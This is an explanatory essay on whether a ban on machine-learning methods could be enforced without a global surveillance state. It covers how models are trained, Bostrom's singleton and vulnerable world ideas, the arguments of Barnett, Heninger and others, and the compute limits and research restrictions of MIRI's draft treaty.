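# Could a ban on general machine-learning methods be enforced without a global surveillance state?

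## What would be restricted, and what a singleton is

A ban on general machine-learning methods would be a law or treaty against research into better ways of building and training artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It differs from a rule about what companies may do with a finished system, and from a limit on the chips that a system runs on. Supporters of such a ban fear that better methods will let someone build a dangerous system with less hardware, and so avoid detection by those monitoring hardware. Critics answer that a method is an idea, which can be sent by email and can't be guarded the way governments guard plutonium. On this view, only a world authority that watched everyone could enforce the ban. Others think that ordinary criminal law, backed by treaties and inspections, would be enough, and some would control the chips and leave the methods mostly unrestricted.

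### How a model learns

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, which engineers call parameters. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Engineers start from arbitrary values, feed in examples and let a computer adjust the numbers little by little. For this the computer needs a measure of how wrong the model is on an example, the loss function. A high loss means a bad prediction. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives how steeply the loss rises as that parameter goes up. Moving every parameter a short way against its gradient therefore lowers the loss. One step of training is

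new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

where the learning rate is a number that the engineers choose to set the size of the step. Training consists of repeating this step, often millions of times.

Take a spam filter that looks for just two words, "prize" and "meeting". It has one parameter, or weight, per word. It adds up the weights of the words that occur in an email and turns the total, z, into a probability of spam with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both weights start at 0, so at first every email gets a probability of 0.5. Now comes an email that contains "prize" and not "meeting", and a person has marked it as spam. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the right answer: −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. For a filter of this kind, the gradient for a word in the email works out as the predicted probability minus the truth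 (1 for spam, 0 for anything else), which here is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. For a word that does not occur it is 0. With a learning rate of 1:

- the weight of "prize" becomes 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5
- the weight of "meeting" stays at 0 − 1 × 0 = 0

The same email now gets a spam probability of about 0.62, and the loss has dropped to about 0.47.

A frontier language model (one of the most capable of its day) is trained with the same step. Each example is now a stretch of text, and the model predicts the next word or piece of a word. There are tens of thousands of possible answers, where the spam filter had two. The loss is still minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the gradient at the model's output is still the predicted probability minus the truth. The differences are the formula between input and output, which has billions of parameters, and the amount of text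 and computing used to fit them. Engineers also refine the step rather than replace it, for example by using a running average of recent gradients.

A law against the training step itself would ban spam filters as well as chatbots, along with software that flags tumours in scans, catches card fraud or predicts the shapes of proteins, because engineers train all of these in the same way.

The methods people argue about are one level up. They include the architecture (the layout of the formula), the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and the training recipe (which data, in what order, for how long). Different fields commonly share these methods too. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017 for machine translation, and it now underlies most language models as well as systems for medical images and protein structures. If a hospital research group invents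 an optimiser, it may well work for training a chatbot.

### Compute, data and methods

Progress in AI depends mainly on compute, data and methods. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a system, and engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Methods, also called algorithms, are the general procedures described in the last paragraph.

The case for restricting methods starts from the fact that compute, data and methods can substitute for one another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) builds on a draft international agreement that Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote with others in 2025 to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The draft combines chip controls with research restrictions. Scher argues that neither would be enough alone, because if only compute were controlled,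 progress would continue through data and methods.

Suppose a treaty caps every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability each year. After three years, a developer could comply with the treaty and still achieve what would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when it was signed. Researchers call this kind of improvement algorithmic progress, and they can only estimate its real speed.

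The draft agreement mostly targets research that would advance frontier capabilities, and perhaps research on better AI chips. It might also cover work that would undermine inspections, such as methods for spreading one training run over many scattered sites. "Restricted research" covers both controlled research, which an agreement monitors, and prohibited research, which it forbids, though Scher's 2026 paper uses the term only for prohibited research. Scher leaves open where the lines should be drawn, which matters a lot because so many fields use the same methods.

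### Four things a state could restrict

Suppose a graduate student thinks of an optimiser that would halve the compute needed for training. A government that wanted to keep it out of frontier systems could step in at four points.

- The idea and its publication. An official could review her paper before it goes out. The United States has precedents: the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block the publication of some patent applications.
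- The experiments. She will want to test the optimiser, and the state could make her register her plans beforehand, as university researchers already do for studies on human subjects. It could also have software screen her code or the activity of the chips she uses.
- The inputs. The state could limit who gets AI chips and how many. Only a few companies manufacture the most advanced ones.
- The finished systems. The state could leave the student alone and forbid anyone to release or run certain models. One mechanism in Scher's catalogue is a chip that runs only models on an approved list.

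Only the rules on ideas and on experiments are bans on methods in the strict sense, and enforcing one is very different from enforcing the other. Ideas are easy to copy, and Scher concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. Experiments, however, require computers, and large experiments require many of them.

The four overlap in practice because watching chips is also a way to police methods. Under one of Scher's proposals, inspectors would review the code of training runs on large, monitored clusters and look for relevant methods that were unknown before the ban. The student could invent her optimiser at home and try it on a small machine, but she could not use it on any big cluster that the inspectors knew about, and nobody would have to read her email to enforce this. Scher acknowledges that the scheme would not cover a secret data centre,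 where a covert project could both develop a new method and train with it.

### What a singleton is

The critics' "world authority" is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can at least prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

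Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broader than "world government". It covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. It also covers a singleton with no central office, in which a moral code spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another and everyone else gains by joining. A singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. All the versions can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

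That is much more than even a strict treaty provides. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to request short-notice "challenge" inspections at any facility in any member state, and the state may not refuse. According to Scher, no member has yet used this right. But the convention addresses only one coordination problem, its inspectorate cannot tax anyone or redraw a border, and members may withdraw.

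Bostrom's text does not support counting a ban that every state upheld out of self-interest as a singleton of the moral-code type. The code has to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society, and a rule against one kind of research falls far short of that.

### Intrusiveness and unity

A phrase like "surveillance-heavy singleton" combines two separate claims. One is about how far enforcement reaches into people's work and private lives. The other is about how many authorities are responsible for enforcement and whether they answer to a higher authority.

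Bostrom keeps the two apart in his own later work. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that some future technology might devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are. He treats policing within states and governance between states as distinct gaps, and holds that some dangers call for closing one of them and some for closing both. The two scales give four combinations:

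| | Many governments, none above the rest | One authority above all others |
|---|---|---|
| Light enforcement | Each country has its own boards that review research proposals | A democratic world republic licenses large data centres and watches little else |
| Intrusive enforcement | Sovereign states accept short-notice inspections at any facility, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention | A world authority monitors every person all the time |

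These are points on two scales, and a real regime could fall anywhere between them. Some cases are easy to misplace. Bostrom writes that a superintelligent singleton might be virtually undetectable in daily life, but its enforcement wouldn't necessarily be light, because people can be watched constantly without noticing. In his best-known picture of total surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software checks the feed for suspicious activity. A single country could run that extremely intrusive system inside its own borders without any power over its neighbours, so there would be no singleton.

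Anyone who says that a ban on methods needs a surveillance-heavy singleton has to show both that it needs heavy surveillance and that it needs a singleton. These claims require different kinds of evidence. If a person with a home computer could do the dangerous research, that is a reason to expect intrusive enforcement. If a major power could gain a decisive advantage by cheating, and the others could neither detect nor punish it, that is a reason to want an authority above states.

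### The early debate

The argument predates the current generation of language models. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) proposed review boards for AI research, comparable to those that vet medical studies. Experts would read each proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, or might lead to artificial general intelligence (systems with roughly human-level ability or above). Work on general intelligence would face measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. As a precedent, they cited the boards that have overseen university research in medicine and the social sciences since the 1970s, and that managed to regulate experiments with little formal power of enforcement. In the table, this proposal falls under light, decentralised measures. Sorting research this way would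 be harder now, because the same methods can produce both a spellchecker and a chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) nonetheless cites the proposal among earlier calls for such boards and sets out a structure for one.

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the legal scholar John McGinnis had already argued against a ban. He was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to give up the technologies that lead to strong AI. McGinnis wrote that if the United States stopped alone, it would only encourage rogue nations to continue, so a ban would have to be global. It would then face the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, and verification would be harder. A bomb requires a few known technologies and a large infrastructure, whereas strong AI has many possible routes and the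 research "can be done in a garage". He doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents, and he thought that willing scientists would struggle to comply, since nobody can predict which discoveries will matter. He wanted the government to fund "friendly" AI instead, with expert panels choosing projects that had proper safeguards.

The garage is the weakest part of McGinnis's argument today. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, an overview of the debate, reports a 2015 objection by Matthew Scherer (a different author from Aaron Scher) that AI was becoming easier to regulate because governments and large corporations were doing a growing share of the work. Frontier training has since moved into very large data centres, much as that objection would suggest. But McGinnis's claim was about research, and someone can start looking for a better optimiser with far fewer chips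 than it takes to train a frontier model.

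## The view that only a global surveillance state could enforce it

A garage is too small for frontier training today. People who think that a ban on methods would end in a police state expect this to change, as chips get cheaper and better methods need fewer of them. Their case is scattered over several essays and policy papers. Put together, it has six steps:

1. A method is information. Anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost, and other people can discover it independently.
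2. The hardware needed to build a dangerous system keeps getting cheaper. Eventually a small group, or even one person, can afford it.
3. One defector anywhere is enough. If a single state, company or individual builds the system, the ban has failed for everybody.
4. A lasting ban must therefore be able to stop any small group anywhere, which means watching everyone everywhere.
5. Some governments will refuse to watch their own people, or will cheat, because advanced AI is so valuable. Only an authority above all governments could make them comply.
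6. So a lasting ban on methods requires a surveillance-heavy singleton.

Steps 1 to 3 are mostly empirical. Few people would deny that methods are easy to copy, but a critic can question how useful a copied method is without engineers or chips. The claim about hardware is a forecast, and the ban itself might slow the progress that makes computing cheap. Whether one defector is enough to defeat the ban depends partly on the ban's purpose. If the purpose is to delay dangerous AI by ten years, the ban can succeed even if someone defects in year eleven.

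Step 4 is an inference, and it fails if there is another way to catch violators. For example, as long as the necessary hardware is too large to hide, inspectors can monitor it instead of people. Step 5 is a judgement about how states behave. A critic could accept the first four steps and still think that governments would police their own territory under a treaty.

### Barnett, Belrose and Thierer

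Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite pause* (2023) comes closest to making the whole argument. (Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a different person.) He defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. He put the chance of such a pause between 10% and 50%.

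Barnett uses an estimate of how much computing the human brain does to infer that 10²⁴ FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much compute cost about $1 million in 2023, and he says the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on chip production raised hardware costs by 1,000%, to eleven times the old price, about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years, would undo the increase. Without a ban, if the price halved every two and a half years, the $1 million training run would cost about $62,500 after ten years and $3,900 after twenty.

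The requirement would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP because of better methods. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that in computer vision the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training a human-level AI with present methods would take 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times Barnett's figure. At that rate, the requirement would fall to his figure after about ten halvings, or seven and a half years. Nobody knows whether a trend from computer vision would carry over to human-level AI, but this example shows why Barnett worries even more about methods than about chips. He thinks that small-scale experiments and freely shared papers produce most of this progress, so stopping it would probably take "an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus" and a police force that suppresses what people ordinarily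 regard as free speech.

Barnett uses tax havens to argue that surveillance would have to lead to world government. Governments generally want a high minimum tax on capital, but a country that undercuts the others attracts their money, and repeated international efforts have not ended this. The reward for breaking a ban on AI would be much larger. Barnett thinks a country that developed AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Bringing every state under one authority might also mean going to war with those that refused to join.

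One weakness of the analogy is that countries can tolerate losing revenue to a tax haven, but would have a far stronger reason to act against a defector if they believed its AI might kill them. Barnett himself calls his conclusion uncertain and limits it to a pause of more than a few decades.

Nora Belrose, who argued in 2023 that a pause would probably backfire, is more concerned about the enforcers. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, quotes her as saying that the global government needed for such a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself. Heninger says that she and Barnett also worry that research would move to places with looser rules, and that better methods would make artificial general intelligence possible on a personal computer. A group in a country with a ban could move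 its work abroad without moving any people, by renting chips over the internet in a country without one.

Adam Thierer goes further and doubts that even a surveillance state would work. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank, he asks who would set up, fund and run such a system. He sees little reason to believe that the United Nations or anyone else could persuade every national leader to open all of their country's scientific work to real-time inspection. He also thinks covering every place where risky research might happen would be practically impossible.

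Thierer also argues that inspectors could not watch scientists only for dangerous work, because the same work has good and bad uses. This problem is particularly relevant to general methods. Inspectors would have to follow all the work and judge every possible application, which could discourage research that makes people safer. Rogue actors would ignore the rules even if they had promised to keep them. He concludes that governments should reject both global bans and mass surveillance, and instead rely on constant dialogue and informal norms while the United States keeps up with its adversaries.

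Thierer's case against controlling compute is less convincing. He writes that people can do AI research at home on standard consumer hardware, but the article he cites for this dates from 2016, before large language models. His argument about political will is stronger. In March 2023, the British government published a plan to speed up AI growth on the same day, by his account, that an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the largest models. It had recently announced £900 million for research computing, including a supercomputer able to run large models. Such spending shows that governments did not want a pause in 2023, though they might still accept one after a serious accident.

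### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Both Barnett and Thierer refer to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck, and it cannot put a ball back. He counts scientific ideas and procedures as technologies, so in principle a machine-learning method could be a black ball.

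The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

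- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly condemn.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

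Bostrom then distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate a world like this.

| Type | What goes wrong | His example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about | "Easy nukes": anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops people before they act |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | "Safe first strike": the side that attacks first survives almost unharmed | Effective global governance |
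| 2b | Many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C | Effective global governance, usually without close surveillance of individuals |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people go ahead in good faith | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | More caution by whoever goes first, if nobody reckless follows |

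In his "easy nukes" story, Bostrom imagines an attempt to ban a field of research. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the glass-and-battery bomb and persuades the American government to close every university physics department. The government can't explain why without giving the secret away. Unemployed physicists guess at the reason, and some guess correctly. Some of these tell their colleagues to impress them, and others publish in protest. Spies and careless employees leak the secret from government laboratories, and scientists abroad discover it independently. Once the secret is out, the only option left is to confiscate glass and batteries, using informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

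The story supports the claim that a ban cannot keep an idea secret forever, but it supports the need for mass surveillance only where the materials are as common as glass. Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have such weapons even though the basic physics is public. A training method likewise does nothing without compute. Whether a ban on methods leads to police raids on homes therefore depends on whether the chips needed to run those methods stay scarce.

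Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, build extremely effective policing, and build effective global governance. He thinks the first two hold only limited promise. He regards stopping invention almost everywhere as a catastrophe in itself. Censorship is at best a stopgap, because others can rediscover what the censors remove. Even if changing motives halved the number of people willing to destroy civilization at great cost to themselves, he guesses this might reduce the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5% or 10%, since a single person might be enough to cause disaster.

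But he does favour holding back particular lines of research. His example is using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce and in his view isn't worth slightly cheaper nuclear energy. Even if someone will eventually develop every bad technology, he thinks a delay can give others time to build defences. A temporary restriction on some AI methods would fit this reasoning.

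### The panopticon and its price

The "High-tech Panopticon" is Bostrom's illustration of extremely effective policing. Software checks the feed from a tag worn by each person and alerts a monitoring station when it detects something suspicious. An officer there can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. Wearers may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Automatic blurring and checks on the officers give some protection against abuse.

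He writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, continuous surveillance of the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. He does not estimate what the system would cost to build today. He also thinks it might pay for itself through savings on police, courts and prisons.

A system like this could enforce even a ban on ideas. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see everything people typed and had on their screens. If someone wrote a forbidden optimiser on a laptop at home, the tag would record it, though the software would still have to recognise the optimiser as forbidden.

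Not all types of danger call for a panopticon. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might produce something like the "safe first strike" problem. He notes that in a race to superintelligence, a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. Such a race involves a few states and companies, so the remedy is cooperation between them. Bostrom finds it unclear how domestic surveillance would help in these cases, and thinks it might even worsen conflict between states.

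AI becomes an "easy nukes" problem only if ordinary people can build a dangerous system with ordinary equipment, so the case for watching everyone depends heavily on the claim that cheap hardware is enough. If that claim is true, AI could be harder to police than Bostrom's bomb, because a person might build a dangerous AI simply to make money, without the destructive intent that bombing a city requires. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, but this objection is much weaker when the catastrophe could be an accident.

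### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. The dangers he mentions include despots who use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and a world government that falls under the control of a harmful ideology and never allows an alternative. He suggests that it may be prudent to begin with partial measures in the riskiest fields, such as tracking key materials and monitoring scientists in some biology laboratories.

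He does argue that waiting for a clear warning could be a mistake, because a panopticon would take many years to build and a vulnerability might give only days or hours of notice. One possibility is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he concedes that this carries some risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent parties to approve its use could reduce that risk. Under the hypothesis, the global authority could be a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency, rather than a federation of equals.

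Some critics have treated this as a firmer proposal than it is. Thierer writes that Bostrom admits the downsides of mass surveillance but suggests it is worth the sacrifice, which is a stronger claim than any in the 2019 paper. Maxwell Tabarrok makes a similar attack on the panopticon in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), but acknowledges that Bostrom offers only one consideration in its favour and no overall verdict. Robin Hanson's criticism in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) is fairer. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance because he considers them well known, and Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new advantages should look equally hard for new disadvantages.

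### One argument, two conclusions

Someone who accepts all six steps can still either give up on the ban or accept the surveillance because the danger is great enough. The choice depends on how likely a catastrophe is without a ban and how bad the enforcement would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unrestricted AI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, that a ban cuts this to 10%, and that enforcing the ban brings a 20% chance of permanent tyranny. If tyranny is just as bad as the catastrophe, the ban is the better bet, because it lowers the total chance of disaster from 50% to 30%. But if the original danger is 10% and the ban cuts it to 2%, adding the same 20% risk of tyranny raises the total from 10% to 22%, and the ban is the worse bet.

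Barnett mostly opposes using a global police state to enforce a ban. He agrees that one would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he wants strong evidence first. In 2023 he did not think there was enough, partly because GPT-4, then a leading model, seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. He also expects the damage to outlast the pause, noting that East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do, decades after reunification.

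Bostrom's later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), discusses the harms of delay and responds to calls for a halt, including one from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They want a global ban to cover research into better AI algorithms as well as advanced systems and their computing infrastructure. Anyone who shares their view that superintelligence means almost certain doom has reason to tolerate very burdensome enforcement, but can still deny that a ban requires a police state.

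His simplest model compares two life expectancies. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy whenever

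(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay while safety research reduces the risk, most of the best waiting times are short, often no more than a few years, and long waits pay off only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderately slow rate.

Bostrom's result depends on counting only the interests of people alive today, and his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* stresses that other important factors would have to be taken into account. But a delay of a few years also weakens the case for a police state, because at the hardware trend Barnett describes, computing becomes about four times cheaper in five years, which is not enough to put frontier training within everyone's reach.

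Bostrom sees risks in a long prohibition whether enforcement is tight or loose. Tight global enforcement might make the ban permanent or lead towards a global totalitarian system, while loose enforcement would let AI development continue in secret programmes and in the least cooperative states. He also warns against pausing AI while work on chips and algorithms continues, because ending the pause could then bring a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability. In the worst case, the pause would last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it. That is a reason to restrict methods as well as training, but restricting methods requires more intrusive enforcement. He sees fewer of these risks in limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI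 centres are idle. He does not endorse any particular policy, but he sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly towards the capability and being ready to pause before full deployment.

### Heninger's reply

Heninger thinks that Barnett and Belrose underestimate ordinary regulation. His example is nuclear power in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules until new plants were uneconomical, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian police state. The 2023 date somewhat overstates the gap, as Heninger concedes in a footnote, because construction of the plant completed that year began in 2013. The rules applied only in the United States, but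 he thinks they slowed research everywhere, and countries that build new plants still use designs from before 1970.

Heninger's explanation is that innovation is hard to move. Most of the progress in an industry comes from one or a few cities that have skilled people, capital and the prospect of profit. If regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually does not reappear abroad, and countries that flout international rules rarely attract innovators. Copying a finished technology is much easier. He therefore expects preventing an invention to be easier than stopping its spread, which favours acting before anyone has found the dangerous method.

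He also challenges the forecast that training will keep getting cheaper. He argues that if a long pause sent money and talent into other industries, algorithmic progress would slow dramatically, so nobody could simply extend the trend from before the ban. That would change the sums above considerably. If methods stayed the same and a dangerous system needed 10²⁷ FLOP, the training run would cost $1 billion at Barnett's 2023 prices. Twenty years of hardware progress alone would reduce that to about $4 million. A company or a small state could still afford that, but a student with a laptop hardly could.

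Heninger's historical cases are less helpful for judging whether one defector could defeat a ban. A foreign nuclear power plant does not undo the effect of American regulation, and a reactor is hard to hide. But his examples also include a researcher in China who genetically modified human beings before the authorities arrested him, and the Soviet Union, which kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against them. Ordinary law can evidently bring a field close to a standstill, but that is not enough if a single success would be fatal.

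Barnett and Heninger disagree less about a ban lasting decades than their titles suggest. According to Heninger, Barnett has argued that ever stricter regulation within existing institutions might hold AI research back for 50 years, and that only a 1,000-year ban would require something more dramatic. Most of Heninger's evidence also comes from pauses of about 50 years, which he considers useful for thinking about a century but much less useful for a millennium. But he doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years either. Each generation would have to convince the next that the institution was worth keeping, and he thinks a police state would collapse if even its elite stopped believing in it. Bostrom's concern about surveillance is a reason to doubt this, because a government that could see every conspiracy as it formed might survive long after people had stopped believing in it.

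## The view that a research ban can be enforced by ordinary law and treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction. They want governments to halt its development until someone knows how to build it safely, which might take decades. They think police, courts and treaties could enforce the halt, including its restrictions on research.

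*Why a research ban?*, a page in the book's online supplement, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private, and that some might set up an underground network to share their results. But it argues that an imperfect ban could still slow research a great deal. It guesses that making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent ...". Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the remaining 0.1% as seriously as they deal with people who try to enrich uranium in a garage. Those who carried on would get far less than today's academic funding, and corporations would no longer put billions of dollars into the field.

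### How many people a law would deter

Yudkowsky and Soares cite no study for the 99.9% figure and do not say which people it covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. If 0.1% of these people defied the law, that would be 5 and 70 people, few enough for a police force to monitor. But Scher and colleagues also think that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000 people. Most of them could not advance the frontier, but the police would not know beforehand which ones could.

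The 0.1% would not be a random sample either, because a law deters cautious people first and leaves those who care most about the work or expect to gain most from it.

This debate includes little evidence on deterrence. Scher writes in his 2026 paper that people and companies usually obey prohibitions, partly because they risk being caught and punished, and he cites a 2013 article by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more reliably than the severity of the sentence. That should help a ban on publishing, because anyone who publishes a forbidden method under their own name is easy to catch. A company that secretly improves its optimiser is much less likely to be caught, at least if the experiments fit on a few machines.

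The 99.9% guess is about publishing, but a ban on methods also has to deter unpublished work, since a company or government can use a method without writing a paper about it. Secrecy would still slow everyone down, because researchers could no longer build on one another's results.

Scher and colleagues cite a legal precedent, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which threatened fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosures. They also warn that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

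### The MIRI draft agreement

The agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, turns this general idea into fifteen articles. An earlier draft accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they describe that draft as a starting point and say that they are not policy experts.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but left everyone else free to continue, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want as many countries as possible to join, although MIRI says the agreement could work without universal adoption.

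An Executive Council would set policy and could act only by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, though it could admit others later. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and maintain technical rules, and either country could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the body could immediately change the training limits or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A researcher in Brazil or France could therefore be subject to a definition of forbidden research controlled by the United States and China.

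The rules on training depend on how much compute a run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits all code and data beforehand, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP |

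The technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests. People could also keep using models from before the agreement, including those that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (2025) puts the cost of a training run at the maximum at around a million dollars, which is very little for a large AI company.

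Governments would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, into monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so together, at full speed, they would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 730 days, to reach the forbidden level. They could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as this, but a run that lasts two years gives them more time to notice.

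MIRI would have preferred to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can measure those before training. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, either. By MIRI's own account, its compute limits are a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough with the methods and data available when the agreement starts, and that illegal research will not bring the requirement below 10²² FLOP, the level below which training needs no permission.

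### What Article VIII forbids

Article VIII is the part that restricts methods. It lists four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities in the direction of superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- ways of spreading training over many sites so that it can take place outside monitored facilities, or of getting round the compute limits
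- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models, remains legal if it does not advance general capabilities. The article covers more than machine learning, because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by another route.

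A Research Controls division within the technical body, with a representative from each member country, would decide which restricted research is controlled and which is prohibited. Governments would have to let the division review controlled research. They could not carry out prohibited research themselves, and would have to "prohibit and prevent" it everywhere in their jurisdiction. The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could redraw them as the field changed, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

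For the graduate student whose optimiser would halve the compute needed for training, the division would have to decide whether halving counts as a dramatic reduction, and it is far from clear that anyone can apply such categories consistently. She could continue under supervision if it classed her project as controlled, but if it classed the project as prohibited, member states could not assist or share the research in any way, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by providing chips. She could not get round this by working for a foreign company and running her experiments remotely in a third country, because all three governments would be responsible for stopping their part of the project.

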